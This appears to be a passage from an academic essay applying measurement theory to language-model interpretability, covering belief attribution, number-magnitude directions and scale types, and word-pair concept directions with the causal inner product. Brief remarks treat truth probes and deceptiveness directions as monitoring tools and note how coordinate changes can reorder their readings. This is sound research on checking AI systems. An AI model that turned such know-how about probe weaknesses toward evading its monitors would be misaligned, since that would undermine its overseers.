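A further question is what a belief attribution describes. *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) traces one answer to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Churchland, Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson, among others, began to argue that "believes that it's sunny outside" works like "is seven feet long". When people say a rod is seven feet long, they use the number seven to pick out its length, not to describe something inside the rod. Numbers can be used this way because the relations between them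 mirror the relations between lengths. On this view, people use propositions in the same way to pick out states of mind.

Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, discussed how this analogy threatens the usual conception of a belief as a relation between a person and a proposition. In a later book of the same title, he developed the alternative at length and argued against the widespread view that having a belief means having an explicit representation in the head that plays a particular causal role.

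If he is right, we have to be careful about which features of the index we attribute to the state. The seven-foot rod is also 84 inches long. Seven is prime and 84 isn't, so being prime is a feature of the number, not the rod. But the rod is twice as long as a rod of three and a half feet whichever unit we use. Similarly, the sentence "The earth is not flat" contains a negation and the word "flat", but that doesn't show that the corresponding state has one part for "not" and another for "flat". "The earth is round" might pick out the same state for most purposes, and it contains neither word.

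A truth probe indexes a model's state with a sentence, which picks it out, and a number, which grades it. The ratio of two scores may be a property only of the numbers, as being prime is, and not of the states they grade. Similarly, we can name a belief with one sentence, but being single may be a property only of the sentence, so it gives us no reason to expect one direction, or one place in the network, to contain the belief. A failed search for a truth direction would therefore not show that the model has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations at all. They look for such representations because they have full access to a model's activations and only limited evidence from its behaviour.

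## Number size: are equal steps along a direction equal steps in the property?

Researchers have no agreed scale of belief to check a truth probe's readings against, but they do have one for number size, on which 20 is as far from 10 as it is from 30. They can run a model on text containing each number, take readings along a direction, and compare the spacing of the readings with that of the numbers. The table gives three sets of readings that would all put 10, 20 and 30 in the right order.

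| Number | Evenly spaced | Logarithmic (log₁₀) | Correct in order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.48 | 9 |
| Second step ÷ first step | 1 | 0.58 | 7 |

If a model encodes number size logarithmically, equal ratios between numbers correspond to equal steps along the direction, so going from 10 to 20 moves the reading as far as going from 20 to 40.

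### An order claim backed by interventions

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama 2 and other models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They covered six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They recorded the activation at the end of the name and used partial least squares (PLS) regression to predict the number the model gave as its answer, right or wrong. PLS looks for directions whose readings vary with the target. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions together predicted the model's birth-year answers with an R² of 0.91, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.

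They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations and asked again. Their definition of a *monotonic representation* requires only that larger quantities lie further along the direction. They measured success with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and ignores spacing. For Llama 2 13B, the correlation averaged 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for populations.

The individual answers show that a high Spearman correlation is little evidence of equal intervals. Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the year of Popper's birth. Edits of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the maximum along one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. The steps in the activations were equal, but the answers moved by 27, 28, 11 and 44 years. Spearman's correlation was 0.98 for this direction, and also for the population of the German town of Zittau, where the answer rose from 40,000 to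 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the space looks monotonic but isn't linear in this direction. They suspect that the model favours numerals that are common in its training data, such as the populations of China and the world, so its answers may themselves be an uneven measure of an edit's effect.

Birth years are also a poor test of spacing. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1800 to 1900 is only about 5 per cent larger than the step from 1900 to 2000, so a logarithmic code and an evenly spaced one would look almost the same.

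### Compressed number lines

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of numbers. They sampled numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups of 40 around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and had each model copy them. To find a number line, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. They then averaged the readings in each group and fitted β, the factor by which the gap between groups grows from one power of ten to the next. Even spacing gives β = 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100. Logarithmic spacing gives β = 1, and a β below 1 means even more compression.

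| Model | β from PCA (no target) | β from PLS (target: the number) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

All the PCA values are much closer to 1 than to 10. LLaMA-3.1-8B's value means little because its readings only weakly followed the order of the numbers (Spearman's correlation was 0.41). With PLS, β was higher for every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute this to PLS being fitted to the numbers, which pulls the readings towards the numbers' spacing. The PCA and PLS values come from different layers, so the fitting may not account for all of the increase. The Mistral figure also has a standard deviation of 8.28.

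A control experiment weakens the case that the compression reflects number size. Larger numbers use more tokens, so AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the PCA analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. The letters gave a β of 0.53 in Pythia, almost the same as the numbers, and 0.60 in Mistral. Both models' readings followed the order of the strings well. A number's base-10 logarithm rises by about one with each added digit, so in this design a code for length would look much like a logarithmic code for size. The numbers varied more along a single line than the letters did, which suggests that length isn't the only factor.

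Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared activations without choosing a line. He averaged the activations for each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 over five sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of averages. In the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was clearest, the difference between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while the difference between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32 per cent. Logarithms also fit better in Mistral and Qwen models. Number of digits accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variation, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of size. Other smooth compressions would give similar correlations, so Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

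### Circles, helices and bell-shaped neurons

These analyses assume that the numbers lie roughly in order along something like a line, but they may instead lie on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do when ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. These networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles.

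You can't order the hours on a clock face by their positions along a straight line. On a vertical line, 12 is at the top and 6 at the bottom, but 11 and 1 are at the same height, as are 10 and 2. Tilting the line only changes which hours are hard to tell apart.

Larger models seem to combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix applied to the list

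a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period this is a helix, which goes round while it climbs. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that interventions confirmed its causal role in addition and subtraction.

When numbers lie on a helix, their order along a direction depends on which direction is chosen. Along a direction that picks out only the first term, the number itself, 10, 15 and 20 have scores of 10, 15 and 20. If the direction also adds five times the cosine of period 10, the scores become 15, 10 and 25, so 15 scores lower than 10. Testing only 10, 20 and 30 would not reveal this, because all three are at the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

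Curves of this kind are common. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that months lie on circles and years on rippled curves, even in simple word-embedding models, and derives both shapes from regularities in how often words occur together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface and that such shapes influence what the model does. A linear probe can still predict a property whose values lie on a curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for a helix-like code for the number of characters in a line of text and found that a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.86.

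Distance along the curve might be a better guide to spacing than a reading along a straight line. On a clock, 12 is twice as far from 6 as from 3 around the rim, but only 1.41 times as far in a straight line. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* recounts a proof by Modell and colleagues that path lengths recover a concept's distances under certain conditions. The activations must correspond to the concept continuously and one to one, and their cosine similarity must fall as distance in the concept grows, at least between near neighbours. That last condition links the geometry to the concept, so it needs separate evidence.

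Cacioli's results count against explaining the compression by numbers spaced evenly along a simple bend. Straight-line distances do level off around a bend. But if they depended only on the difference between two numbers, and always grew with it, ranking pairs by distance would give the same order as ranking them by difference, so the correlation between the two rankings would be 1. Cacioli found correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 for differences and 0.93 to 0.96 for differences in logarithms.

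The same problem about order arises with single neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and found neurons in every model whose activity closely tracked number size. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only *monotonic* ones, whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number grows. They then fitted a quadratic curve to each neuron's activity, tested it on held-out numbers, and found that every model also had *bell-shaped* neurons, which respond most to a number in the middle of the range.

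The first method missed bell-shaped neurons because they can have little or no linear correlation with the number. For example, a neuron with activity 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1 for the numbers 1 to 5 has a linear correlation of exactly zero, although a quadratic fits it well. An activity of 3 could mean 2 or 4, so this neuron alone isn't enough to order the numbers. Bell-shaped neurons were common among the 30 best neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models and rare or absent among the 30 best in Qwen, though the proportions depend on the thresholds Wu and colleagues chose. In Llama, Phi and Mistral, the neurons kept roughly the same curve when numbers were written as words, such as "seventeen" instead of "17". The two curves had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so these neurons don't merely detect digits.

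Sparse autoencoder features can behave the same way. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, and each feature became active on only one arc.

### How the target sets the spacing

Suppose three neurons each respond to one number, so that the activations for 10, 20 and 30 are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A linear probe with weights 10, 20 and 30 gives the numbers equally spaced scores. Weights of 1, 1.30 and 1.48 give logarithmic spacing, and weights of 30, 10 and 20 put the scores out of order. All three probes fit their targets perfectly. The activations are all the same distance apart, so the order and spacing of the scores come entirely from the targets.

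Real probes can often fit more than one scale equally well. Cacioli trained a probe to predict the logarithms of 26 numbers from activations with 4,096 entries, and it achieved an R² of 1 at every layer. With so many entries and so few numbers, a probe could nearly always fit the numbers themselves or their squares just as well.

Testing the probe on new numbers helps, because the probe in the three-neuron example would have no weight for a number outside its training data. But even when the activations follow a smooth curve such as the helix, different probes can give different step sizes. A probe that reads only the helix's first term, a, gives equal steps between 10, 20 and 30. A probe that adds 19.5 times the sine term of period 100 gives readings of 21.46, 38.55 and 48.55 from the same activations. Its steps are about 17.1 and 10, in the same ratio as the steps between the numbers' logarithms.

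A high R² is also weak evidence that equal steps in the number produce equal steps in the reading. If the readings for 10, 20 and 30 were exactly their logarithms, a straight line through them would still have an R² of 0.98. For 10, 100 and 1,000, it would be 0.82.

The word "linear" has caused confusion in this debate. In Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), the probes predict log₂(x) in all the experiments, for numerical stability. If a probe's readings are accurate, they rise by one each time the number doubles, so the spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli cites the paper as finding an evenly spaced code, but "linearly" in the title describes the probe. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) likewise reports that models encode magnitude "as linear directions", which doesn't by itself imply that equal steps along the direction are equal steps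 in magnitude.

### Getting intervals out of comparisons

A claim that intervals are equal needs evidence about gaps that doesn't come from the probe's own target. *Difference measurement* starts from comparisons between pairs, such as whether the gap from 10 to 20 is at least as large as the gap from 20 to 30. The comparisons must be consistent, and gaps must add up. For items in increasing order, if the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from a′ to b′, and the gap from b to c is at least as large as the gap from b′ to c′, then the gap from a to c must be at least as large as the gap from a′ to c′. Given enough items and a few further conditions, some function f always gives larger gaps larger differences. This function is unique except for its unit and zero, so it gives an interval scale. For example, if the gaps from 10 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80 are all equal, f is logarithmic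 over those numbers.

Straight-line distances on a circle can break the condition about adding up. On a clock face, the distances from 0 to 6 and from 6 to 12 are both longer than the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. But 0 and 12 are the same point, so the distance from 0 to 12 is zero, which is shorter than the distance from 1 to 3.

We can also compare gaps using the model's behaviour, by counting two numbers as closer when the model confuses them more often. Cacioli had models compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio of the two numbers, as a logarithmic scale predicts. Mistral's depended more on their difference, although the distances between its activations were logarithmic too. Mistral's result is doubtful evidence, because the model was right only half the time on plain digits. But in both models,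 changing the activations along a magnitude direction affected the answers most in early layers, and had little effect in the layers where the distances were most clearly logarithmic. Either a single direction doesn't capture how the later layers use size, or the model doesn't use the spacing of the activations there to compare numbers.

Luce and Tukey's method, *conjoint measurement*, derives intervals from only the order of outcomes that depend on two factors, so no one has to compare gaps. The table gives invented percentages for how often a model picks the row's number as larger than the column's.

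| | Against 27 | Against 18 | Against 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 | 55 | 85 | 95 |

Can we give each row and each column a value, so that adding the two puts all nine cells in the right order? One requirement is *double cancellation*:

if (20, 27) ≥ (10, 18) and (30, 18) ≥ (20, 12), then (30, 27) ≥ (10, 12).

If each cell is a row value plus a column value, adding the first two inequalities gives the third, because the values for row 20 and column 18 appear on both sides and cancel. In the table, 30 ≥ 15 and 85 ≥ 80, and 55 ≥ 35 as required. If the 55 were 32, every row would still rise from left to right and every column from top to bottom. But no row and column values could produce that table as sums, because 32 is less than 35.

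The same condition applies to other choices of rows and columns. The original table passes them all, because adding row values of 0, 3 and 4.8 to column values of 0, 2 and 3.5 puts all nine cells in the right order. That order also shows that the step from 10 to 20 is larger than the step from 20 to 30, even though both raise the first column by 25 points. With 10 against 27, changing the opponent to 18 raises the percentage from 5 to 15, while changing the 10 to 20 raises it to 30, so the step from 10 to 20 has more effect than the change of opponent. With 20 against 27, the same change of opponent raises the percentage from 30 to 60, while changing the 20 to 30 raises it only to 55, so the step from 20 to 30 has less effect than the change of opponent.

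If the table is rich enough, it determines the values except for the choice of unit and zeros. A researcher could then check whether a probe's readings are spaced the same way as these values. Heinzerling and Inui, AlQuabeh and colleagues, and Cacioli didn't test double cancellation.

### Rasch scaling: intervals of what?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a statistical model can supply intervals in place of such tests. The Rasch model gives each person an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is

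p = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)),

so the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − δ. *Measurement and Mind*, a critical review, cites a proof by Fischer that θ is unique apart from its unit and zero. Many psychometricians conclude that a test which fits the model measures ability on an interval scale. They can point to conjoint measurement for support, because ability and difficulty combine additively in the log-odds, as rows and columns do in the table.

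The critics reply that the proof is about the parameter θ, not the attribute. According to *Measurement and Mind*, the psychologist Joel Michell argues that researchers need independent evidence that ability has a quantitative structure before they can use the model to measure it. A good fit doesn't provide that evidence, because the model can also fit data that are only partly ordered. Wood showed in 1978 that it fits simulated coin tosses very well. Kyngdon directly checked the cancellation conditions on reading-test data that fitted the model, and found that the conditions held only in particular circumstances.

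The critics' point is clearer in different notation. If we write A for e^θ and D for e^δ, the model becomes p = A/(A + D), which makes exactly the same predictions. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the steps between them are no longer equal. The test answers fit both versions equally well, so someone who prefers θ needs a reason from outside the data.

The *Rasch paradox* is a further objection. Suppose people made no errors, answering every question below their ability correctly and every question above it wrongly. We could use their answers to rank people and questions, but not to measure the distances between them. More accurate testing would therefore turn an interval scale into an ordinal one, which seems backwards. A defender could answer that errors are evidence of distance, since a person who rarely fails a question is probably well above it. This works if the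 same distance produces the same error rate everywhere on the scale, but that is close to what the intervals were supposed to establish.

A logistic probe has the same form as the Rasch model, with w·h + b in place of θ − δ. If the probe fits well, equal steps in its score are equal steps in the log-odds of the label. Showing that they are also equal steps in the property requires the same outside evidence.

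### Between ordinal and interval

If nobody can show that a scale's intervals are equal, the usual advice is to treat the scale as ordinal and allow any increasing transformation. Cristian Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* (2022) that this advice is often too strict, because a researcher who knows that the intervals are unequal may still know a good deal about them. Suppose she knows that every interval is less than three times as large as any other. Then she can conclude, as she couldn't on an ordinal scale, that a rise of three levels is always larger than a rise of one, because each of the three intervals is more than a third of the single one.

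His main example is a scale he calls *ordinal\**, which allows only increasing transformations that are straight or bend downwards, as the logarithm does. It allows more transformations than an interval scale but fewer than an ordinal scale. If three readings are 0, 5 and 8, every allowed transformation keeps the first rise larger than the second. If they are 1, 2 and 4, the second rise is larger, but taking logarithms makes the two rises equal.

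Larroulet Philippi also asks what a researcher would have to believe for the ordinal rules to be right. One of those rules forbids comparing the averages of two groups unless the same group has the higher average under every increasing transformation of the scale. If the intervals are equal, a higher average on the scale means a higher average in the property. The less equal they are, the weaker the evidence that a higher average on the scale gives about the property. On his analysis, this evidence becomes worthless only if the researcher is certain that the intervals are wildly unequal, or if she can't rule out any degree of inequality. Few researchers are in either position. Even Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, may not meet either condition. Mohs thought that its intervals were fairly similar except for the last, and later measurements largely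 confirmed this.

A technical difficulty is that ordinal\* allows transformations that bend downwards but not their inverses, which bend upwards. Larroulet Philippi notes that results by Narens cast doubt on whether representation theorems exist for scales between ordinal and interval. Partly to avoid needing such theorems, he defines scales by what researchers know about the intervals.

Number directions fit this middle ground well. The PCA results rule out even spacing for most of the models but don't show exactly how the directions compress size. A researcher who knows only that a direction compresses size can infer that, of two equal rises in the reading, the one higher on the scale corresponds to the larger increase in the number, but not how much larger. Deceptiveness has no known sizes to plot the readings against, so we don't even know whether a deceptiveness direction compresses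 or stretches differences at the high end.

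## Word-pair directions: which numbers survive a change of coordinates

Two language models can have different activations and still behave identically. If we stretch the activations at the output layer along one axis and shrink the model's word vectors along that axis by the same factor, the probability of every possible next word stays the same. This change alters only some of the numbers that researchers read from a direction. Directions built from pairs of words make it easy to see which, because they belong to the output layer, where the mathematics is simple.

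### From king and queen to a direction

A language model turns the text so far, or context, into a vector λ, the activation at the last layer. It also stores a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token). The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log(P(queen)/P(king)) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this formula to define what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction. It specifies a concept by *counterfactual pairs*, words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for the concept male⇒female. If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way, the shared direction γ̄ represents the concept. People choose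 the word pairs that give the direction its name, and those pairs don't determine its length.

They estimated such directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B by averaging the differences. They then left out one pair at a time and checked whether its difference pointed along the direction estimated from the other pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did.

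If a pair's difference is exactly α times γ̄, with α positive, the log-odds for that pair are α(λ·γ̄). The word-pair direction therefore works as a probe whose readings measure how far the context favours one word of the pair over the other. The multiplier α may be larger for "king" and "queen" than for the French "roi" and "reine", so the unit depends on the pair. But α cancels in the ratio between two contexts, so if one context has twice the log-odds of another for one pair, it has twice the log-odds for every such pair. The zero is also shared, so a context that makes "king" and "queen" equally likely would have to make "man" and "woman" equally likely too. Real pairs fit this strong prediction only roughly, partly because "queen" can also refer to a chess piece or a rock band.

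### Measuring and intervening

To change what the model does, an experimenter adds a vector to λ, so a direction for intervening belongs with the contexts and not with the words. Park and colleagues define it by pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which change the odds of the target concept and leave other concepts alone. Adding c times this direction, λ̄, changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by

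c λ̄·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The change should be positive for pairs that differ in the target concept and zero for pairs that differ in a *causally separable* concept, which can vary freely while the target stays the same. English⇒French is causally separable from male⇒female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but not from English⇒Russian. Capitalisation is also separable from gender, so making a context more female should leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

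Each concept now has two directions, γ̄ for measuring and λ̄ for intervening. Researchers often use one vector for both, and so assume that the two directions are the same.

### A change that leaves every probability alone

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every context vector λ by Aλ and every word vector γ by A⁻ᵀγ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

(Aλ)·(A⁻ᵀγ) = λᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀγ = λ·γ.

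All the products stay the same, so the next-word probabilities do too. The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that it can't single out one version of the vectors.

Suppose A = diag(2, 1). This doubles the first entry of each context vector and halves the first entry of each word vector. The table shows how this changes two perpendicular directions among the contexts, and a probe with weights w and an activation h.

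| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two context directions | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 0 | 0.6 |
| Probe weights w | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Activation h | (3, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Probe output w·h | 4 | 4 |
| Projection of h onto w scaled to length 1 | 2.83 | 3.58 |

The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, here (4 − 1)/(√5 × √5) = 0.6. Interpretability researchers often use cosines to measure how similar two directions are. In this example, the change of coordinates takes two directions from unrelated to fairly similar without changing the model's behaviour.

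The probe's output stays the same because we transformed its weights along with the word vectors. The projection onto the unit-length version of w changes because the new coordinates give w a different length. That length is the same for every input, so the ratio of two inputs' projections onto w stays the same, but a comparison of one input's projections onto two different directions can change.

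Readings taken with a difference between average activations depend on the coordinates. Subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gives a vector d that transforms like a context. If d·h is then used as a reading, A changes both vectors in the same way and does not cancel. With d = (1, 1), the activations (3, 0) and (0, 4) have readings of 3 and 4. After the change, d is (2, 1), the activations are (6, 0) and (0, 4), and the readings are 12 and 4. The order has reversed, so AUROC can change too. Multiplying d by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix removes this dependence, because the result transforms like probe weights.

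Parallel vectors stay parallel under any invertible linear change of coordinates, and a vector twice as long as another in the same direction stays twice as long. Angles can change, so "the step from king to queen is parallel to the step from man to woman" is a safer claim than "the gender direction is nearly perpendicular to the French direction".

### The causal inner product

We need a further principle to fix angles. Park and colleagues require causally separable concepts to be at right angles, and look for a new product of word directions, γ̄ᵀMγ̄′, that meets this requirement. They call it a *causal inner product*. It also connects measuring a concept with intervening on it. If γ̄ᵀMγ̄′ is zero for every concept γ̄′ that is causally separable from γ̄, then adding Mγ̄ to a context changes none of those concepts. An intervention direction should have this property, so λ̄ = Mγ̄.

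To find M, the paper assumes that for two separable concepts with intervention directions λ̄ and λ̄′, the numbers λ̄·γ and λ̄′·γ are statistically independent when γ is the vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Independent numbers have zero covariance, so λ̄ᵀCov(γ)λ̄′ = 0, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, substituting λ̄ = Mγ̄ and λ̄′ = Mγ̄′ gives γ̄ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄′ = 0, so γ̄ and γ̄′ are at right angles under the inner product defined by M, as required.

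This product stays the same after the change of coordinates because the covariance changes along with the vectors. Suppose the two entries of the word vectors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Applying A = diag(2, 1) changes the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and their ordinary cosine falls from 0 to −0.6. But the variance of the first entry falls to 0.25, so the new product multiplies that entry's contribution by 4. The result is 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0, as before.

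In a space with d dimensions, the assumption leaves d numbers in M free. These numbers set the relative units along different concepts, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they have no principle for choosing. Two separable concepts that lie along the axes are at right angles whatever the units. But the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71 if both axes count equally, and 0.89 if the first counts four times as much. The assumption therefore supports claims that two concepts are at right angles better than it supports any particular cosine between related concepts.

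### How good is the evidence?

When Park and colleagues compared the directions for all 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The larger values were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. An arbitrary inner product showed none of this structure. The ordinary inner product showed some of it, but it also gave large values between the direction from common to rare words and many concepts that are separable from it.

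The small values are weaker evidence for the causal inner product than they look. LLaMA-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. *Whitening*, the change of coordinates that makes the variance equal in all directions, also lowers cosines generally. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening substantially lowered cosines among 2,000 sampled word or text vectors in each of seven models. The better evidence is that related concepts kept large values when most others didn't.

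Park and colleagues also tested interventions at the last layer. Adding the male⇒female direction there raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. An addition at the last layer changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context, and that amount depends only on the vectors' dot products, so this result mostly repeats the finding about angles. The intended words also rose to the top of the whole vocabulary, which is a more independent result. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely next word at a strength of 0.2, and "king" had dropped out of the top five at 0.3.

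Later results are mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that an autoencoder trained on word vectors learned no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps carry a concept direction from one language to another in 17 models. Whitening followed by a rotation did better than the rotation alone in 50.3 per cent of cases. When they applied the same amounts of stretching along random axes instead, the figure was 51.0 per cent, so the word vectors' own axes gave no advantage. This counts against using the geometry to carry directions between languages, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular. They also appear to whiten activations with the formula for word vectors, although the two kinds of vector transform in opposite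 ways when the coordinates change.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, criticise the earlier work, which three of the four authors co-wrote. They point out that log-odds are not probabilities. The odds of "King" against "king" can stay the same while both words become much less likely. They also call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", because the weights belong with the words. Their alternative is to measure a step in the activations by how much it changes the model's output distribution. For a small step δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is approximately

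½ δᵀ Cov(γ | λ) δ,

where the covariance now weights each word by its current probability. This number survives every choice of A, and it needs no list of concepts. But the covariance depends on the context. If the model is almost certain of the next word, it is close to zero and even a large step hardly counts. The same vector therefore has a different length in different contexts, and no single unit applies to the whole space.

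### Do the trained weights fix the coordinates?

One could reply that nobody has to choose between equivalent models, because LLaMA-2-7B has one set of weights, which fixes the coordinates. Any two researchers who compute the same cosine from those weights will get the same answer. Training may also favour some coordinates over others, even though the objective doesn't. Park and colleagues suggest that the starting weights, or some implicit effect of training, may explain why the ordinary inner product worked as well as it did.

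Normalisation layers make this reply stronger. LLaMA models repeatedly divide an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a learned number called a *gain*. If we doubled one entry of every activation before this step, the divisor would change, and adjusting the weights couldn't in general restore the original output. We can rotate all the activations between layers, or rescale them by a common factor, and adjust the weights to compensate. Neither change affects cosines or ratios of lengths, so between layers these numbers are the same in every version of the network that the architecture allows.

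At the output layer, however, the gains come after the division. Doubling the first gain and halving the first entry of every output word vector leaves all the probabilities the same, and the model is still an ordinary LLaMA-2. This is the change A = diag(2, 1) from the table. So the architecture allows changes of coordinates that alter cosines between the word-pair directions Park and colleagues studied, but none that alter cosines between activations inside the network.

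Fixing the coordinates also doesn't show that a cosine measures how similar two concepts are. That requires outside evidence, such as human ratings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the ordinary cosines between directions for qualities that people can rate with the correlations between the same qualities in a survey. The cosines and the survey correlations had a correlation of 0.76. Whitening made the model's readings for individual words agree less with human ratings, perhaps because people's judgments also mix qualities that could in principle vary separately.

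The choice of inner product depends on what the cosine is meant to measure. The causal inner product suits questions about which concepts can vary independently, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it that way for concepts in several languages. The ordinary product may suit questions about human associations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a third product, which applies to activations instead of word vectors and puts the basic units of the representation at right angles.

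### Identifiability and scale types

The calculation with A shows that certain changes leave the probabilities unchanged. A uniqueness theorem, like the one for length, must also show that no other changes do. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier proofs of this for models whose vectors have the same number of entries. The proofs require that the context vectors span the whole space and that the differences between word vectors do too. Under these conditions, two models with identical next-word probabilities have the same context vectors up to an invertible linear map.

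Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that don't meet these conditions. Suppose the word and context vectors have three entries, but the word vectors differ only in the first two. The third entry of a context vector then never affects the relative odds of two words, so it can be anything, and context vectors that are parallel in one model need not be parallel in another with the same probabilities. Equivalent models have to match only in the parts of the vectors that affect the odds. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property such as "the step from easy to easiest is parallel to the step from lucky to luckiest" holds in all the equivalent models or in none. Such a property is meaningful in the measurement theorist's sense, because its truth doesn't depend on which equivalent model we have.

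Researchers who study learned representations call this subject *identifiability*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) defines an *equivalence class* as a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to that class if the evidence determines the class but not which member of it is correct. The class has the same role as the permissible transformations of a scale.

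| What the evidence leaves open | Strongest claim about one variable | Scale type |
|---|---|---|
| A positive multiplier for each variable | B is twice A | ratio |
| A positive multiplier and a constant for each | B − A is twice C − B | interval |
| An increasing function for each | B is above A | ordinal |
| Any invertible linear mixing of the variables | none | none of Stevens's |

The last row has no counterpart among Stevens's scales because he considered one property at a time. Suppose text A has a sentiment score of 1 and a topic score of 3, while text B has a sentiment score of 2 and a topic score of 0. B is higher on sentiment. But if the evidence allows mixing, sentiment plus topic is an equally good coordinate, and A is higher on it, by 4 to 2. Theorems of this kind often allow negative multipliers too, so researchers may have to decide separately which end of a variable means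 "more".

Joshi and colleagues use pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts as evidence to rule out mixing. Under the method's assumptions, sparse shift autoencoders trained on these pairs recover the concepts up to their order and a multiplier for each. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues also suggest that classification needs representations only up to a linear map and a constant, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. The suggestion about classification fits the fact that w·h survives a change of coordinates.

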